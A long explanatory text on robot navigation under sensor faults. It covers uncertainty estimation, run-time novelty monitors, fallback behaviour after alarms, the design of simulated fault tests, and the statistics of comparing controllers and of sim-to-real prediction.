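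Imitation has a similar problem if the teacher has better information than the student. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and the teacher turns 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half, depending on which side is clear. A fault hides the obstacle's surroundings from the student, so it can't tell the two cases apart. With the heading loss used for the fly-brain robot, 2[1 − cos(θ̂ − θ)], turning 30 degrees to either side gives an average loss of 0.5, while driving straight ahead gives only 0.27. The student therefore learns to drive into the obstacle, although the teacher never does. A teacher that slowed down or stopped whenever the student's readings were too poor to choose a side would give it a safer example to copy.

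## Whether a controller can tell that its input is unfamiliar

When a fault occurs, a robot can slow down or ask for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. Training on known faults does not help the robot recognise faults that engineers did not anticipate. Some robots therefore have a run-time monitor, a program that checks during each run whether the controller's input or behaviour still resembles normal operation.

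### Why the command itself gives no warning

A neural network computes weighted sums, so it produces an output for any input of the right size. A controller that outputs a speed will output one even for a black image or a scan full of noise, and the speed alone doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar.

Some controllers give a probability for each action, but a high probability doesn't show that the input is familiar. Suppose a network computes a score s and turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In training, s stays between −3 and 3, so the probability stays between 5% and 95%. Heavy noise produces a score of 8, and the network turns left with a probability of 99.97%. The score measures only how strongly the input favours left over right, so it can be high even when the input is far from the training data.

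### Two kinds of uncertainty

*When to ASK* (2026) describes the two kinds of uncertainty that researchers usually distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data cannot reduce it. For example, nobody can tell from one picture of a blind corner whether a person is about to come around it. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from a lack of training data. It is high for an input unlike any in training and falls once training includes similar inputs.

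A sensor fault that was absent from training should raise model uncertainty. Training the network on the fault should then lower model uncertainty, but the uncertainty from noise stays high if the fault hides the obstacles. Model uncertainty therefore corresponds roughly to unfamiliar input and uncertainty from noise to missing information, the two causes of failure that a matched control separates. A network can also learn to estimate the noise in its data, but an estimate learned from clean readings is unreliable under a new fault.

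### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to copy their input. The encoder compresses a picture x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into a picture x̂. The monitor computes the average squared difference over the n pixels,

e = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

and raises an alarm if e exceeds a threshold. Because the list is short, the autoencoder learns to reproduce mainly what is common in its training pictures, so unfamiliar pictures usually come out worse.

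Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used this method on a robot that steers by camera. According to *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021), they set the threshold at a high percentile of the errors on the training pictures. The robot followed its network in familiar kinds of places and drove 50% faster there than with a safe baseline controller. In unfamiliar places, it went back to the cautious behaviour and collected more training pictures. Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), reports that the robot could start with no training and improve as it drove.

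Reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar pictures that are easy to copy. A plain black picture from a dead camera, for example, contains so little detail that an autoencoder might reproduce it well. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore also measures how far the picture's compressed list of numbers is from those of the training pictures.

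### Disagreement between predictions

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. In one version, called bootstrapping, each network starts from different random weights and trains on a random sample the same size as the full training set, with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. All the networks learn common situations well, but only about three in five train on a situation that occurs once in the data, so their predictions for it tend to differ.

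Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network by switching off a random selection of its units, recording the output, and repeating with a different selection. Unlike sensor dropout, it runs while the robot drives.

The variance formula is the same for both methods. If N predictions of the chance of a collision are p₁ to p_N, with mean p̄, then

V = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The total uncertainty about whether a collision will happen splits exactly into two parts:

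p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + V

The sum on the right is the average uncertainty within each prediction, which represents noise, and V represents the lack of training data. If every prediction is 0.5, V is 0 and the noise term is 0.25. If half the predictions are 0 and half are 1, the mean is still 0.5, but V is 0.25 and the noise term is 0.

According to *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), ensembles are often more accurate and better calibrated than dropout, but they require much more computation. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes both methods as too slow for real-time robots and instead trains a network to output its prediction and both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass.

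A deeper objection is that networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake on a black picture, which makes V low. For similar reasons, Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles or dropout would give accurate uncertainties far from the training data. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. A network trained only on city streets learns to process only city streets, however much data it has, so its uncertainty on a country road may not mean anything.

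### Four faults around a moving obstacle

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, tested disagreement on sensor faults directly. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting one moving obstacle, which stood for a pedestrian. It received the obstacle's position, velocity and size as numbers, not as a picture. Five networks with memory predicted the chance of a collision for each of 11 possible headings, and each network ran 20 times with different dropout. The robot then took the heading with the lowest cost

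200·V + 25·p̄ + 2·t

where t is the estimated time to the goal. Suppose the direct route has p̄ = 0.1, V = 0.08 and t = 10, and a detour has the same p̄, V = 0.01 and t = 14. The direct route costs 38.5 and the detour 32.5, so the robot takes the detour. Without the first term, the costs would be 22.5 and 30.5, and it would go straight on.

None of the faults appeared in training. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in velocity. The table gives V summed over the 11 headings. It also compares the robot's collisions to those of an otherwise identical robot that ignored V.

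| Condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | About the same |
| Noise | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Velocity masked | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | About the same |
| Position masked | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose under every fault. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the largest possible sum is 2.75. With the position masked, the predictions must therefore have split fairly evenly between almost certain collision and almost certain safety.

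Larger rises in uncertainty did not always bring larger benefits. Dropped observations produced the second-highest uncertainty, but using V did not reduce collisions, although the robot reached its goal sooner. The cost formula may partly explain this. If a fault makes all headings equally uncertain, V adds the same amount to each cost and does not change which heading the robot chooses.

These averages also don't give a detection rate. Lütjens and colleagues averaged over whole runs, and the values at single steps under noise may well overlap with those in normal driving. The experiment doesn't resolve the doubts about camera images either, because its input was a handful of numbers, which is much simpler than a picture.

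The small input also kept the computation fast. Together, the 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on average, which fits into a control loop that runs 10 times a second but not into the fly-brain robot's 20-millisecond step. Each network had only 16 memory units, and an image network would need far longer without parallel hardware. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) still uses 60 passes to estimate how uncertain a legged robot's predicted footholds are.

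### A monitor inside a navigation controller

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, built the monitor into the controller itself. For each picture, the controller's image layers output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature instead of a single number. Training favours features that help to predict the human driver's command, and penalises each one by

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is 0 if μ is 0 and σ is 1, and 4.5 if μ is 3 and σ is 1. Familiar pictures therefore get low totals, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total is too high. The method needs only the original recordings of successful driving, with no examples of failure.

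They installed it in two controllers on a four-legged robot: DECISION, which has memory, and GNM, which steers towards a picture of the goal. They ran 20 trials for each kind of failure. When all the pictures turned black, both controllers detected the failure every time and eventually called for help, though with only 20 trials the true detection rate could be as low as 86%. Both detected 90% of obstacles that suddenly appeared close by. DECISION recovered from 85% of these and GNM from 70%. DECISION also detected every blocked path, but it freed itself in only 75% of the trials where a few local moves would have been enough.

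Wang and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on 90 normal recordings and 90 with a failure. They plotted detections against false alarms for many thresholds, and the version with memory did best. They give no single false-alarm rate, and none for the trials on the robot. The scoring was also fairly generous. Each recording lasted 10 seconds, with any failure at 8 seconds, and an alarm on any later frame counted as a detection. At 10 frames a second, that leaves 20 frames, so random alarms on 1% of frames would detect 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of the failures.

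Studies of robot arms report detection and false-alarm rates more explicitly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors features inside the controller. On a task with a stove, its best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful runs. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm. The monitor missed all four attempts that failed at the first cup, because they ended before the arm reached any state the monitor had learned.

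Detectors of unfamiliar input did worse in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which tested five of them on π0.5, the arm controller from the frozen-camera experiments. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.70. This measure is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.70 could mean that a detector catches 70% of failures and interrupts 30% of successful runs. But an arm can fail on a familiar picture, for instance by gripping badly, and a detector of unfamiliar input cannot catch that. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well such detectors would notice a broken sensor.

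### One false alarm every ten seconds

At 10 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision produces one false alarm every 10 seconds on average. If the alarms were independent, only about one run in 400 would last a minute without a false alarm. In an eight-hour day with one real fault, the robot would average 2,880 false alarms. To average one an hour, the rate would have to be 1 in 36,000 decisions, or about 0.003%.

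For this reason, counting false alarms per run makes more sense. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a successful run contains any alarm. It also measures the average time to detection, but only over failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor that misses all the difficult failures can therefore still have a short average detection time.

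Wang and colleagues choose their threshold with conformal prediction. They cut normal recordings into equal-length segments and average the scores at each step across one group of segments. For each segment in a second group, they find the largest amount by which the score rises above that average. To limit alarms to at most 5% of normal segments, they set the threshold far enough above the average to exceed this amount in 95% of the second group. With 10-second segments, that still allows a false alarm about every 200 seconds. The guarantee also assumes that new driving resembles the recordings, and a new building breaks this assumption even if the sensors work perfectly.

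Waiting for several alarms in a row also reduces false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for consecutive unfamiliar observations combined with high uncertainty about the action, because a single odd frame rarely ruins a run. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a 1% rate, a controller making 10 decisions per second would produce three in a row about once in 28 hours. But successive frames look alike, so a strange poster that triggers one alarm will probably trigger 20. Waiting also delays the response, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 30 centimetres in three decisions.

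### What the robot does after an alarm

How much a false alarm slows the robot depends on the fallback, which is what the robot does after an alarm. Suppose a learned controller drives 50% faster than a safe one, as in Richter and Roy's experiment, and a false alarm interrupts it after every 10 seconds of driving. If each alarm switches the robot to the safe controller for 5 seconds, its average speed is 33% higher than the safe controller's. If each alarm stops the robot for 5 seconds, its average speed is the same as the safe controller's.

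Stopping also takes time. In Duckietown's *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, a small wheeled robot made an emergency stop when a detector flagged an unfamiliar obstacle within 60 centimetres. Over 40 trials, it stopped an average of 14.5 centimetres short of the obstacle, but it hit the obstacle in five. The margin shrinks quickly at higher speeds. With half a second of delay and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a robot needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second and 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

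A drone can't simply stop. It falls if it cuts its motors, and to hover it has to correct its position constantly. If the failed camera also supplied the position estimate, the hovering drone drifts and may hit a wall. Landing is often better, but only if the ground below is clear.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) used a penalty for uncertainty that grew with speed, so a quadrotor and a model car moved slowly until their uncertainty fell. Lütjens and colleagues removed speed from the penalty because a vehicle that brakes hard in fast traffic may be hit from behind. Their robot steers away from an uncertain area rather than slowing down inside it. They also point out that an abrupt switch to a safety controller can make a vehicle unpredictable for the people around it.

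Wang and colleagues' robot tries several responses in turn. A heat map shows which part of the picture raised the score. If that part is on the left or right, the robot rotates away from it. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its latest commands in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, it halts and calls for help. Using the heat map, DECISION recovered from 17 of the 18 sudden obstacles it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose its response at random.

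The same procedure is less convincing when the pictures are black. Help came 5 seconds after the first alarm with DECISION and 10 seconds after it with GNM, and until then the robot was apparently trying to recover without sight. It can back along the path it has just walked without a camera, but it couldn't see anyone who may have stepped into that path. A fallback should rely only on sensors that still work, so a monitor that detects a failed camera should probably skip the manoeuvres and call for help at once.

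### Harmless novelty

McAllister and colleagues point out that reconstruction error is too pessimistic because it measures how unusual an image is, whether or not the unusual part matters for driving. Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may drive perfectly well under a black one.

One method starts with an autoencoder whose encoder gives a range of possible lists of numbers for each picture instead of a single list. The program draws several lists from this range and decodes each into a picture that resembles the training data. It then runs a collision predictor on these pictures and measures how much the predictions vary. If the ceiling is an unfamiliar black, the decoded pictures may show ceilings of various familiar colours, but the predicted collisions stay the same, so the program raises no alarm. If an unfamiliar object stands in the way, some decoded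 pictures should contain an obstacle and others not, so the predictions disagree.

In simulation and on data from a real model car, the method improved four standard predictors, so the car could drive itself more of the time for the same share of crashes avoided. But McAllister and colleagues offer no guarantee, because the encoder is also a network and can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar pictures. They also expect the encoder to filter out features that hardly varied in training. This helps when the feature is a droplet on the lens, but if it is a kind of obstacle absent from training, the decoded pictures might all dangerously show clear floor.

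InFeR also learns from the driver's commands, which should make it less sensitive to irrelevant changes. In one example, it highlighted a closed door in the robot's path, while an autoencoder with the same type of score highlighted the texture of the floor. But InFeR raised some alarms too early because of chairs and tables.

### A dead sensor whose output looks normal

A monitor that scores one picture at a time cannot detect a camera that keeps sending its last picture, because an autoencoder reconstructs that picture well and the members of an ensemble give similar outputs for it. A monitor with memory could in principle detect that the picture isn't changing, but the InFeR trials didn't test this, since their sensor failures were all black pictures. Monitoring the commands doesn't help much at first either, because the robot arms with a frozen wrist camera moved almost normally for about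 a second.

A simple check detects a frozen camera better than a learned one does. Real cameras add a little grain to every picture, so two successive pictures are almost never identical, even if the robot stands still. Several identical pictures in a row therefore probably mean that the camera has frozen. The software can also compare sensors. If the wheels have turned far enough to move the robot half a metre and the picture has not changed, either the camera has frozen or the wheels are slipping, and both are reasons for caution.

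Another option is to monitor progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a controller with constant output can stall or drift off course, which a test for erratic commands would miss. A robot that knows its distance to the goal could raise an alarm if that distance has not shrunk for 10 seconds. This alarm would have caught the robots that stalled in the noisy part of the Cranfield maze, but it would come too late for a drifting robot, which travels 5 metres in 10 seconds at half a metre per second.

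Lütjens and colleagues found a related failure with working sensors. They trained their robot among obstacles that made way for it and tested it among ones that did not, but its estimated uncertainty hardly rose. They suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the uncooperative obstacles looked familiar because cooperative ones also move in straight lines when far away. In the second case, the readings resembled those from training even though the obstacles would go on to behave differently.

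A faulty reading is sometimes identical to a correct one. For example, a dead laser can return all zeros, and so can a working laser in a large empty hall. If 5% of normal scans are all zeros and the laser is dead 0.1% of the time, an all-zero scan comes from a dead laser in only about 2% of cases. No monitor can distinguish the two cases any better from that one scan. To do so, it needs a second sensor that covers the same area or a status signal from the laser.

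## How simulated tests are built and how far they can be trusted

A simulated fault test runs the same controller through the same buildings with and without a fault and compares the scores. The researcher chooses the fault, its strength, when it starts and stops, and where it enters the software. These choices can determine whether a controller passes, and a badly built test can record crashes that never happened.

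### Where the fault enters

A simulator produces a camera picture in stages, and a fault can enter at any of them. The renderer draws the scene, a sensor model adds the flaws of a particular camera, and the software passes the result to the network as numbers.

In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) varied the lighting in a simulated building. Their platform, VLN-PE, runs on the simulator Isaac Sim and tests robots that follow written instructions. NaVid, which uses only colour images, succeeded in 22.4% of runs with the ceiling light at its daytime setting, 10.0% at the night setting, and 11.2% with a lamp on the robot instead. The success rates of two smaller networks that also use depth changed by less than 2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit the depth camera, but the difference could also come from training, since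 the smaller networks had trained on this platform and NaVid had not.

A lamp on the robot lights the wall ahead and leaves the sides dark, so the pattern of light depends on the shape of the room. A program that only darkens the finished image does not reproduce this pattern.

Simulated sensor noise can depend on distance, as it does in real depth cameras. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) describes tests with a simplified noise model of a common depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435, and with several kinds of artificial noise. The strongest artificial noise had a standard deviation of 0.05z² metres at a distance of z metres, or 5 centimetres at 1 metre and 80 centimetres at 4 metres.

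Jiang and colleagues add all the NavTrust faults between the sensor and the network, so their code does not depend on a particular simulator. The drawback is that shaking appears only as motion blur and does not affect how the robot moves.

The point at which a simulated test adds noise determines which programs receive the faulty reading. The simulator that Wisniewski and colleagues adapted for the Cranfield maze originally inferred collisions from the laser scan. Suppose such a program reports a crash whenever any of 20 readings falls below 0.3 metres. If a robot is 2 metres from every obstacle and each reading has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a single reading falls below the limit about 4.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 falls below it is about 60% at each step, so most runs would end in a false crash within a step or two.

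Wisniewski and colleagues replaced this detector with a signal that the simulator sends when two objects touch. They also removed a reward term that depended on the laser's distance to the nearest wall. Otherwise, noise would have changed the reward as well as the observation.

### Strength, duration and timing

A controller tested with only one noise model can look robust or fragile, depending on which model is used and how strong the noise is. The system in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* was largely unaffected by noise modelled on the RealSense camera, but it failed under the strongest Gaussian noise. The study attributes this failure to the fixed formula the system uses to compute a map from depth readings.

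Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know the exact noise distribution. Wisniewski and colleagues describe theirs as Gaussian noise "ranging between 0-5 meters", but a Gaussian distribution has no upper or lower limit. If the program only added distance, obstacles would look farther away than they were. If it also subtracted distance, the scan would contain obstacles that did not exist. The robot could behave quite differently in each case, so anyone explaining why it stalled would have to check the published code.

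An error repeated on every move takes a robot further off course than errors of similar size that vary randomly. The simulator behind ROBUSTNAV could not vary friction between floors, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues imitated friction by changing the length of each 25-centimetre move. In one version, every move in a run is too long or too short by the same amount, up to 15 centimetres. In another, each move has a new random error, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. After 20 moves, a constant error of 10 centimetres puts the robot 2 metres from where it should be. Independent errors partly cancel and typically total 10 × √20, or about 45 centimetres.

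The simulator's clock can cause timing errors. The Cranfield simulation ran at four times real speed, so a one-second blackout timed by the computer's clock lasts four seconds for the robot. How often the controller acts also matters. In *NavRL++* (2026), a navigation controller lost little performance at 5 decisions a second, but its success rate fell significantly at 2. A missing frame leaves a slow controller driving longer without new information than it does a fast one.

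### Faults kept for the final test

ROBUSTNAV's rule is that its test faults should stay out of training, but a published score can still be too high if a team trains ten controllers without those faults, tests all ten on them, and reports only the best result. If all ten have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 test runs, the best will score about 58% on average, by luck alone. A fair test needs one set of faults for choosing a controller and another set, with new runs, for the published score.

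### Noise settings in the simulators

Simulators differ in which built-in faults they include. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that Habitat has models of visual noise and inexact movement, with the movement noise based on measurements of a real robot called LoCoBot. A multiplier sets the strength of the movement noise, and a separate setting turns wall sliding on or off. But Habitat's ordinary depth images are ideal, which is why Jiang and colleagues chose the depth faults they did.

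The Isaac Sim platform lets researchers control the type and brightness of the lamps. For the Cranfield tests, run in the Gazebo simulator, Wisniewski and colleagues built the noisy and blacked-out zones themselves.

The default settings can also leave out flaws that matter. For example, the noise-free laser in Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's fly-brain tests delivers a full scan 50 times a second. They leave a more realistic scanner, which refreshes 10 times a second, to future work. With that scanner, readings could be up to a tenth of a second old. A robot turning at 90 degrees per second rotates 9 degrees in that time, about the angle between two neighbouring rays, so an obstacle could appear one ray away from its true direction. They therefore measured the benefit of adding a better laser than a real robot would carry.

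The renderer can introduce unintended faults of its own. Wang and colleagues tested NaVid in a laboratory scene that they had reconstructed from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting. NaVid kept turning on the spot and succeeded in only 5.8% of runs. The researchers suspect that the cause was slight rendering noise that people would not notice. Adding a camera fault to this test could have lowered the success rate only slightly, because it was already close to zero.

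### Scores that flatter a controller

Averaged over K faults, the retention score is

R = (1/K) Σ mₖ/m₀

where m₀ is the clean score and mₖ the score under fault k. A controller that ignores its sensors has a true retention of 1, however bad it is. The random controller that Wang and colleagues used for comparison moved an average of 11 centimetres per run and still succeeded in 3.0% of runs, apparently because some goals are close to the start. No camera fault could make it worse.

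Low clean scores also make the ratio unstable. A controller with 4 successes in 100 clean runs can easily have 6 in 100 runs with a fault, which gives a retention of 1.5. Jiang and colleagues warn about this problem and report the success rates as well. Retention can be misleading for better controllers too. A drop from 40% to 36% gives a retention of 0.9 and a drop from 90% to 72% gives 0.8, but the second robot still reaches its goal twice as often.

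Counts of collisions and falls are also hard to compare when one robot travels much less than another. In the reconstructed laboratory, the two-legged robot fell in 4.7% of runs with NaVid and in 42.8% with CMA-CLIP, a smaller network that had not trained in that laboratory. But NaVid moved the robot only 1.44 metres per run on average, while CMA-CLIP moved it 12.06 metres, so the rates per 100 metres were almost the same, at about 3.3 falls for NaVid and 3.5 for CMA-CLIP. A fault test should therefore report the distance travelled, along with the separate shares of runs that end in success, a crash or a time-out.

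### How many runs a test needs

Chance alone makes a measured success rate differ from the true one. With n independent runs and a true rate p, about 95% of measured rates lie within

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true rate. Near 50% success, this margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 runs and 4.4 points for 500. To halve the margin, a researcher needs four times as many runs. For the difference between two controllers with 500 separate runs each, the margin is 6.2 points, because both scores vary.

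The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they often are not. It gives a margin of 3.0 points for ROBUSTNAV's 1,100 point-goal runs, but those runs take place in only 15 apartments. If one apartment has a narrow doorway that the robot can't pass, many of its roughly 73 runs will fail for the same reason. If results in the same apartment have a correlation of only 0.05, the test is as precise as about 240 independent runs, and the margin rises to 6.3 points. This wider margin applies to conclusions about new apartments, which is what most readers care about.

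### Paired tests

Researchers can compare two controllers more precisely by giving both the same test runs. The program sets up each run from a number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same obstacles, start and goal. A hard arena then lowers both scores, so its difficulty has little effect on the difference between them.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi used McNemar's test for such pairs. It ignores the runs in which both controllers succeed or both fail. If only controller A succeeds in b runs and only controller B in c runs, the test computes

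(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose controller A succeeds in 300 of 500 runs and controller B in 275. If the two sets of runs were independent, this 5-point difference could be due to chance. Now suppose both controllers were run on the same seeds, and A alone succeeds on 45 of them and B alone on 20. McNemar's test with continuity correction gives 24²/65, about 8.9, which is clearly significant. But if A alone succeeds on 135 seeds and B alone on 110, the result is 24²/245, about 2.4, which is not significant. Pairing helps only when the controllers mostly succeed and fail in the same arenas.

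A study with many comparisons also needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. With 24 comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 71% if the comparisons were independent. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 24, so a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large no more than about 0.2% of the time. They also point out that a nonsignificant difference does not show that two controllers are equally good.

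### Why more test runs do not replace more training runs

Five thousand test runs of one network measure its performance very precisely, but they give no information about how a retrained copy would perform.

Suppose the true success rates of retrained copies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average near 50%. For K copies with n test runs each, the standard error of the measured average, in percentage points, is

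√(25/K + 2500/(K·n))

With one trained copy of the controller and 500 test runs, the standard error is 5.5 points.
Increasing the test runs to 5,000 lowers it only to 5.0, while splitting the original 500 runs evenly among five copies lowers it to 3.2. Training five copies takes much more computation than training one, which is probably why many studies train only one.

Readers of a graph can mistake error bars from repeated tests for error bars from repeated training. Wisniewski and colleagues tested each Cranfield controller in five sets of 100 runs, and their error bars apparently show how much those sets differ. For DreamerV3 in the 3-metre blackout zones, they report a standard error of 6.8 points. With 500 runs and a 73.2% success rate, chance alone should produce a standard error of only about 2 points. The 6.8 may instead be the standard deviation between the five sets, since some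 of their captions call the bars standard deviations. Chance alone would make that about 4.4 points. In either case, the bars do not show how much the results would vary if DreamerV3 were trained again.

### Whether better in simulation means better on a robot

A precise simulated score is useful only if it helps predict how real robots will perform. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested this for point-goal navigation with working sensors. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a copy in the Habitat simulator. In both the real room and the copy, nine learned controllers each drove five routes three times in each of three obstacle arrangements. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

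They measured the correlation between the scores of the nine controllers,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is controller i's score in simulation and yᵢ its score in reality. A value of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. With Habitat set up as in its 2019 competition, r was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly every controller succeeded almost always in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Of the 36 possible pairs of controllers, nine changed order between simulation and reality when ranked by SPL.

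Much of the mismatch arose because simulated robots took shortcuts by sliding along walls. Kadian and colleagues tested Habitat with sliding on and off and with 11 strengths of movement noise. With sliding off and no noise, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and only five pairs changed order.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the best of 22 settings was chosen using the same nine controllers and the same room that produced the reported result. With only nine controllers, the 95% interval around 0.844 is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. A test in a new room with new controllers would be fairer.

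The best setting had no movement noise, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the noise model did not match their robot's conditions. A sensor noise model could have the same problem, so adding a noise model does not automatically make a simulator more predictive.

The correlation has two other limits. The real robot located itself with a laser scanner, which had an average error of 7 centimetres. With wheel measurements and motion sensors, the error was 40 centimetres, twice the permitted distance from the goal. Scores can also be highly correlated without being equal. Controllers that score 60%, 70% and 80% in simulation and 10%, 20% and 30% in reality have a correlation of exactly 1.

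### Searching for objects in real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, compared three ways of searching for an object, with 60 runs each across six homes. A modular system with a learned exploration component succeeded in 81% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones. A classical system that always explores the nearest unknown area scored 78% and 80%. An end-to-end network fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes.

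That last comparison mixes two networks. The one that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its runs in a real home. For the six homes, Gervet and colleagues then chose a different version, trained only by imitation learning, with the real robot's camera settings and an object recogniser trained on real photographs. This version scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes. With 60 real runs, that fall is much too large to be due to chance.

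The four versions tested succeeded in 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% of simulated runs, but in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% of runs in one real home. Choosing the version with the best simulated score would therefore have selected one that never succeeded in that home. However, each version had only ten real runs, so the difference between three successes and none could be chance.

The modular system scored similarly in simulation and reality but failed for different reasons. Five of its six real failures came from depth errors. Noise could make the map show a doorway seen from an angle as blocked, and mirrors and televisions also produced false distances. None of these failures could occur in simulation, because the simulated depth camera was perfect. More than half of the simulated failures came from misidentified objects, which caused no real failures. A designer who relied on the simulation would have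 worked on object recognition, although the real robot mainly needed better depth readings.

Gervet and colleagues also give a correlation of 0.70 between the modular system's results on individual runs in one home and in its simulated copy. This figure is probably the share of runs with the same outcome in simulation and reality, rather than a true correlation. They list values of 0.20 and 0.30 for the two networks that failed every real run, and both values equal that share. A true correlation would be undefined for these networks because their real results never vary. If 0.70 is also the share of matching runs, the modular system's two simulated failures and one real failure all happened in different runs.

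### Tests with faults on real robots

Neither of these studies added sensor faults on purpose, so they do not show whether a simulator can predict how much a dirty lens lowers performance. A simulator could rank controllers correctly on clean images and still get the effect of blur wrong. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much each fault reduces success in simulation and in the real world, then compare the drops.

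VLN-PE does not fill this gap, although the term "physical settings" can suggest that it does. These settings are simulations in Isaac Sim, where robots walk, collide and fall realistically. Wang and colleagues report that existing controllers' success was 34% lower there, in relative terms, than in Habitat. This shows that controllers can depend on the peculiarities of one simulator, which is a reason to test in more than one.

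Jiang and colleagues ran a small test with faults on a real robot, comparing ETPNav with the colour-only Uni-NaVid. With clean sensors, both took the same number of steps. With noisy low light and with black-out, Uni-NaVid failed while ETPNav still arrived. This matches the simulated results, but the study reports one outcome per condition and doesn't give the number of trials. If both systems had a 50% chance of success under each fault, this pattern would appear in one experiment out of 16. The study also describes no real runs with depth faults, which caused the largest losses in simulation.

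*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, October 2026) includes more real runs, using a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. The fault they test is a set of up to ten round patches of noise, which cover less than 10% of the picture and stay in the same place. To find harmful arrangements, a search program first measures which parts of 51 representative pictures influence the steering most and places patches mainly there. Over 1,000 rounds, it keeps the arrangements that change the steering most while altering the fewest pixels.

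The program then runs these arrangements in Gazebo, because a wrong steering command does not always take the rover off the track. In the median search, 70.0% of the arrangements did, compared with 53.85% for a search without this guidance. These figures measure how well the search finds weak points, not how often a dirty camera would cause a failure, because the search looks for the places where dirt does the most harm.

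Sohail and colleagues next tried 60 arrangements on the real rover, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track. Of the failures predicted by simulation, 95% also happened in reality (precision 0.95), but simulation predicted only two thirds of the real failures (recall 0.67). Because the sample was split evenly, these rates imply that about 47% of the arrangements that were harmless in simulation made the real rover fail.

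Some of those failures may not have been caused by the patches. After a recharge, the rover had to complete two laps without a fault before continuing, but a rover that leaves the track on one lap in five would pass this check 64% of the time. The recall also depends on the share of sampled arrangements that failed in simulation. If 70% had failed instead of half, the same error rates would give a recall of about 0.83.

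On this evidence, it makes sense to change a controller that fails in simulation, but not to place much trust in one just because it succeeds there. Real runs can provide stronger evidence, but they take time. A team needs 59 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 5% of runs under a given fault. At six minutes per run, the time Kadian and colleagues needed, testing each fault would take about six hours.
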